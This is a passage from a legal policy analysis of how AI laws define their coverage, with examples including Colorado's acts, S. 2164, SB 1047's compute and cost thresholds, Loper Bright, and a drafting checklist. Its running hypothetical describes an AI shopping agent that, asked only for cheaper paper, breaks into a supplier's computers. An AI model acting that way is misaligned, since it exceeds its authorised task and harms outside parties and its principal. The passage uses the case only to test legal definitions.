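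Colorado also regulates chatbots under a second 2026 law, the Chatbot Safety Act. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the law takes effect on the same day as the ADMT act and requires companies to estimate users' ages, tell users that they are talking to AI, protect minors and respond to signs of suicidal thinking. The law firm Seyfarth says the law targets general-purpose conversational AI for consumers. Because this separate law covers conversations, the legislature has good reason to keep chatbots used for things like discussing homework out of the ADMT act.

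This defense is weaker for the manager's chatbot. The Chatbot Safety Act mainly protects the person using the chatbot, and the applicants the manager rejected never used it. Under the draft rules, an internal chatbot that only a company's staff can use would also not count as accessible to the general public. If the ADMT act's exclusion depends on the supplier's intention, an employer could give its managers a private chatbot, let them use it for hiring and owe applicants no notice under either law. Nothing in the act suggests that the legislature wanted to spare employers who ignore chatbot companies' terms of use, though it may have wanted to spare the companies themselves.

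Older laws still apply to many of these cases. Colorado's act states that using automated decision-making technology is no defense to obligations under other laws, and employment discrimination is illegal whether or not a manager relies on a chatbot. But the 112 applicants may never learn that a chatbot was used.

The older laws are less reliable in the agent's case. Breaking into a computer is a federal crime, but the main statute generally requires intentional access, and an employer that asked only for cheaper paper may not have intended a break-in. The supplier could sue for its losses if it discovered and traced the break-in, but only after the damage was done. A duty to test an agent is meant to find the problem before it causes damage.

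## What drafters can do differently

A drafter who wants to cover the manager's chatbot, the shopping agent and the small distilled model has to decide what should trigger the law. The trigger could be how people use a system, what it can do, how its developer trained it, how big the developer is, or what harm someone causes. Each trigger misses some cases, so many bills combine several.

### A broad term with limits elsewhere

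The Algorithmic Accountability Act, pending in the Senate as S. 2164, defines the software it regulates broadly enough to include a spreadsheet. Other defined terms limit its duties to large companies and critical decisions. A company can't easily escape a law written this way by changing its technology.

Winters recommends putting narrower categories under the broad term. Washington State's SB 5116, which never passed, had one category for systems that make final decisions "without human intervention" and another for systems that only inform a human decision-maker. A law could require an audit for the first and a notice for the second. An employer whose recruiter reviewed every score would then avoid the audit but still have to notify applicants. Under California's ADMT rule, by contrast, proper human review removes the ADMT duties.

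The main drawback of this method is that ordinary businesses have to work out whether the law covers them. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) criticize Texas's HB 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025 but did not pass. Under the bill, almost any choice that could materially affect someone's access to a job counted as a decision. An employer that advertised a vacancy on social media might therefore have needed an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm determined who saw the advertisement.

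This is a good argument for defining "decision", which S. 2164 doesn't do. A drafter could limit the word to an outcome that grants, refuses or changes the terms of something on the bill's list. That would exclude the advertisement, but it would also exclude software that shows housing advertisements only to certain groups. Winters lists a federal case against Meta over that practice among the events behind the 2019 bill.

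### Two definitions in one law

The *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Arnold and Bernardo, 2025) points out that laws against algorithmic discrimination and laws on frontier models concern different systems and different companies. A legislature can still cover both kinds of system in one act if it defines them separately.

Connecticut did this in May 2026 with SB 5, a law of 39 sections that also covers companion chatbots and AI-related layoffs, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*. Its employment part covers technology that processes personal data and whose output is "a substantial factor used to make or materially influence an employment-related decision", as quoted on Mondaq. The manager's list of eight names fits this definition well. Another part bars frontier developers from punishing employees who assess catastrophic risks and reasonably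 believe that the developer is endangering the public (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

Separate definitions let legislators amend one without disturbing the other, but they can leave some cases poorly covered. For example, if an AI agent breaks into a supplier's computers, a definition limited to employment decisions doesn't apply, and whistleblower protections at the company that trained the agent's model do little for the supplier.

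Drafters of the part on frontier models also need to exclude large models with narrow uses. A model bill on product liability from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, leaves out models for "a single, well-defined task within a constrained operational environment". This wording would probably exclude a model that only controls one factory's machines. A model that designs proteins for any customer is a harder case, because it has a single task but a largely unconstrained environment.

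### Duties on the company

Ball, who later advised the White House on AI, and Ramakrishnan would base frontier regulation on the developer rather than its models. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The duties could then extend to all of the company's risky activities, including how it protects its secrets and uses its models internally.

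A compute threshold can miss small but capable models. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, beat many larger models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047. Some dangers also don't come from any one model. For example, a spy might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage a safety system.

Training compute is also hard to define. Suppose a training run fails after 6 × 10^25 operations, and the developer restarts it from a copy saved at 4 × 10^25 and finishes at 9 × 10^25. The steps that produced the final model total less than 10^26 operations, but the developer performed 1.1 × 10^26 in all because it repeated some of the work. Drafters who base a law on spending don't have to decide which figure counts.

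Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, whose products can become risky overnight because of something the bank does. A law that covers the company also doesn't need to define when a modified model becomes a new one, because it can require the developer to report at regular intervals any dangerous abilities in its models.

A company might try to avoid coverage by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. The authors answer that banking and labor law already have tests for companies under common control, and that so few companies work at the frontier that such a scheme would be obvious. They concede that they have no very good answer for small developers whose models lag behind the frontier but are still dangerous.

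The sample clause has its own weakness, a vague capability test for which expenses count. It counts only spending on research that aims at abilities comparable to "typical human cognition". The vagueness would matter little for a company that spends $20 billion a year on such research, but a company near the threshold could dispute the label.

The closest federal text is the pending FRONTIER Act, which combines a compute threshold with spending and revenue tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider such hybrids a sensible intermediate step. The hybrids don't help job applicants, and Ball and Ramakrishnan don't claim they would.

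### A number that an agency can change

A compute threshold is simple to apply, but it goes out of date. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (2024) describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and warns that definitions based on a proxy for a proxy easily drift from their original purpose.

US export controls had the same problem in the 1990s and early 2000s, when they defined a supercomputer by its theoretical speed in millions of operations per second. Ordinary computers soon passed the limit, so the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly. Eventually the unit became obsolete, and the controls were "ineffective at best" for several years. An agency therefore needs the power to change the unit as well as the limit.

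Few bills let an agency amend their thresholds. SB 1047 would have let a California agency change only the number of computing operations in its threshold. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, contrasts the European Union's AI Act, which lets the European Commission amend its thresholds, with California's SB 53, which requires only an annual review.

The main drawback of this method is delay. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a federal rule can take several months to several years, and White House review of major rules typically adds several months. Congress can shorten the process by setting a deadline or waiving some steps. It can also set a starting number that applies until the agency acts, as SB 1047 did.

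### Defining terms after *Loper Bright*

The Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) now largely determines whether a federal agency's definition survives a lawsuit. It overruled the Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision, which had required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of a statute if Congress had not clearly answered the question.

The Court held that this conflicted with the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires judges to decide "all relevant questions of law". Congress may leave a word unclear by accident, so an unclear word doesn't show that Congress wanted the agency to choose the meaning. Judges must now find the best reading themselves, though they can still give weight to the agency's experience.

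The Institute for Law & AI illustrates the change with a dispute about motors. In 2010 the Department of Energy decided that a "small electric motor" could have up to three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above one horsepower was too powerful to be small. The court found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the department. Today a judge would probably compare the two readings and pick the better one. If Congress regulated "frontier models" without defining the term or saying who should, a developer could challenge an agency's threshold in the same way.

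A bill can avoid much of this risk by expressly authorizing an agency to define a term. The Supreme Court accepted that Congress may do this, and cited a labor law whose terms apply "as such terms are defined and delimited by regulations of the Secretary". A judge then checks that the agency stayed within its authority and gave sound reasons. In September 2024, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a minimum-salary rule because Congress had explicitly let the Department of Labor "define and delimit" the terms of an exemption.

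The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) explains that once a court has settled the best meaning of a statute, an agency probably can't adopt another. But an agency with express power to define the term may be able to revise its definition even after a lawsuit. That may be the greatest benefit of granting this power, because the technology changes every few months.

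A bill that authorizes an agency to define terms has to name the right ones. Walker and Corcoran (2026), in *A Bright Spot for Lawyers Seeking to Build on Loper Bright*, describe an opinion by Judge John Bush about a labor law that the Supreme Court had cited. Bush concluded that the Labor Department had gone too far because its rule depended on the employer's status, and none of the terms it could define depended on that status. On that reasoning, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would have trouble defining "decision" under S. 2164, because the bill directs it to define other phrases but not that word.

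A grant of authority can also be too broad. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, which is usually easy to do. Courts also expect clear authorization before an agency decides a question of great economic or political significance. The Institute for Law & AI gives the hypothetical example of an agency that uses a compute threshold for ten years and then adds a capability test to cover a new kind of model. A skeptical court might hold that Congress had never clearly authorized the new test. The AI Civil Rights Act's clause letting the FTC add any process it considers "appropriate" could face a similar challenge.

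A safer grant would name the term, the aim and the permitted measures:

> The Secretary shall define "frontier model" by regulation to cover the most capable general-purpose models, using training compute, test results, development spending or a combination of these. Until the regulation takes effect, the term means a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

Companies could still argue about which models are "the most capable", but an agency that switched from compute to test results could cite statutory text that allows the switch. *Loper Bright* concerns federal agencies. State courts have their own rules on deference, so Colorado's attorney general doesn't face exactly the same test when defining "materially influence".

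### Testing for capability

A capability test avoids the weakness of compute thresholds because it covers a dangerous model however efficiently the developer trained it. President Trump's June 2026 executive order uses such a test for hacking ability. But capability tests come too late to govern training, and, as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, they can discourage developers from looking for dangerous abilities.

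The version of SB 1047 that the California Senate passed in May 2024 defined covered models by capability as well as compute. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model trained with less if its developer could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a 10^26 model would have in 2024. A distilled model could have met the capability test. But no publicly known model had used that much compute in 2024, so developers would have had to compare their models with a hypothetical one.

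When the State Assembly replaced the performance test with the $100 million cost test, it also changed "or" to "and", which mattered at least as much as the choice of measure. The performance test had been an alternative to the compute threshold, so it brought more models under the definition. After the change, a model had to meet both the compute threshold and the cost test, so the cost test could only reduce the number of models covered.

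The Institute for Law & AI also suggests defining frontier models by how well regulators understand them. Federal law treats a chemical as new if it isn't on the Environmental Protection Agency's list, and a model could similarly count as frontier until officials had studied it. This would keep the category small. But officials might study a model and find it dangerous, so a separate rule would have to cover it after it left the category.

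### Naming no technology

In the closing chapter of the handbook by Cavello and colleagues, Nicholas Garcia argues that some laws prompted by AI need not mention it. Discrimination, deception and unsafe products are older than AI, and a law against the harm doesn't depend on a contested definition of AI. He also warns that definitions can favor the technology legislators know. For example, early US telecommunications law was written for voice calls over dedicated circuits, and lawyers later struggled to classify networks that sent data in packets.

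Federal credit law generally requires a lender that rejects an applicant to give the reasons, whether a loan officer, a formula or a chatbot made the decision. A similar law for hiring would cover the manager's chatbot, and no one would have to decide whose intention counts or whether he "substantially" relied on it.

The drawback of a technology-neutral law is that it covers everyone. If it required employers to explain rejections, an employer that read every résumé and rejected 112 applicants would have to write 112 explanations. Neutral laws also work badly when legislators want a company to act before any harm occurs. A law that requires companies to test powerful models for hacking has to specify which models it covers, and Garcia accepts that definitions are sometimes unavoidable.

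### How the methods handle the hard cases

The table assumes a typical law of each kind, with hiring on its list of decisions where it has one.

| Method | Manager's chatbot | Agent that breaks in | Unused distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad term with companion terms | Covered | Missed, unless the law lists actions as well as decisions | Missed until someone uses it |
| Two definitions in one law | Covered | The model's developer may have duties | Missed if the second definition relies on compute |
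| Duties on the company | Missed | Covered if the developer is large | Covered if the developer is large |
| Adjustable compute threshold | Missed | The model's developer has duties | Covered only if the agency sets a very low number |
| Capability test | Missed | Covered if the test includes hacking | Covered if the test includes hacking |
| No technology named | Covered | Covered if the law forbids the harm | Missed until someone causes harm |

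The most promising combination for these three cases is a law on uses and a law on large developers. This combination would still miss a small company's dangerous model, which only a capability test is likely to catch.

### One clause, redrafted

S. 2164 covers the manager's chatbot but not the shopping agent. The following clause keeps the bill's phrase "serves as a basis" and adds actions:

> A business shall assess the harm that software could cause before using it (1) to produce a result that serves as a basis for a critical decision, or (2) to take an action that affects anyone outside the business and that no person has individually approved. A supplier's purpose in making or selling the software is irrelevant.

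The first part covers the chatbot's list of names. The last sentence prevents the employer from arguing that the chatbot's maker never intended it for hiring. The second part covers the agent's emails, order and break-in, whether or not an agent can make a "decision". A companion term would have to define "harm" to include stolen data and lost money, because assessing the agent only for discrimination would be pointless.

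The new clause also covers far too much. It includes out-of-office replies, a dental practice's appointment reminders, an online shop's order confirmations and automatic rent payments, because they affect outsiders and nobody approves each one. The first part still covers a spreadsheet that adds up three interviewers' grades. The new clause could also make a business responsible for a chatbot that a manager uses on a personal account without telling anyone.

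Changing "an action" to "an action that the software selects" would exclude fixed replies, reminders and payments. The definition would still cover programs that reorder stock when prices fall or bid for advertising space, most of which are harmless. A drafter could exempt small businesses, but people applying for jobs at those businesses would then lose protection. Drafters would probably do better to require a short written assessment first, and a full test only if that assessment found a serious risk.

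### Before copying a definition

Anyone who borrows a definition from another bill should check these points:

1. **Defined words.** Look up every defined term inside the definition, and copy or replace each one. The Securing Elections From AI Deception Act lost its main limit when its drafters left out "consequential action".
2. **Circles.** Make sure that no two terms define each other, as "covered ADS" and "profile" did in California's AB 1018.
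3. **Original purpose.** A definition that suits an inventory or a research budget may be too broad for a law with penalties, and worse for one that preempts state law.
4. **Current status.** Find out whether the source passed and whether anyone has amended it since. Colorado's 2024 wording is still in circulation, although the state has replaced it.
5. **Whose intention.** If the text says "intended" or "marketed", specify whether it means the developer, the deployer or either.
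6. **"And" and "or".** Check whether each condition widens the definition or narrows it.
7. **Power to update.** Name the agency, the exact term it may define and the measures it may use.
8. **Test cases.** Try the finished text on a spreadsheet, a hiring product, a general chatbot, an agent and a small but capable model, and write down who would have duties in each case.
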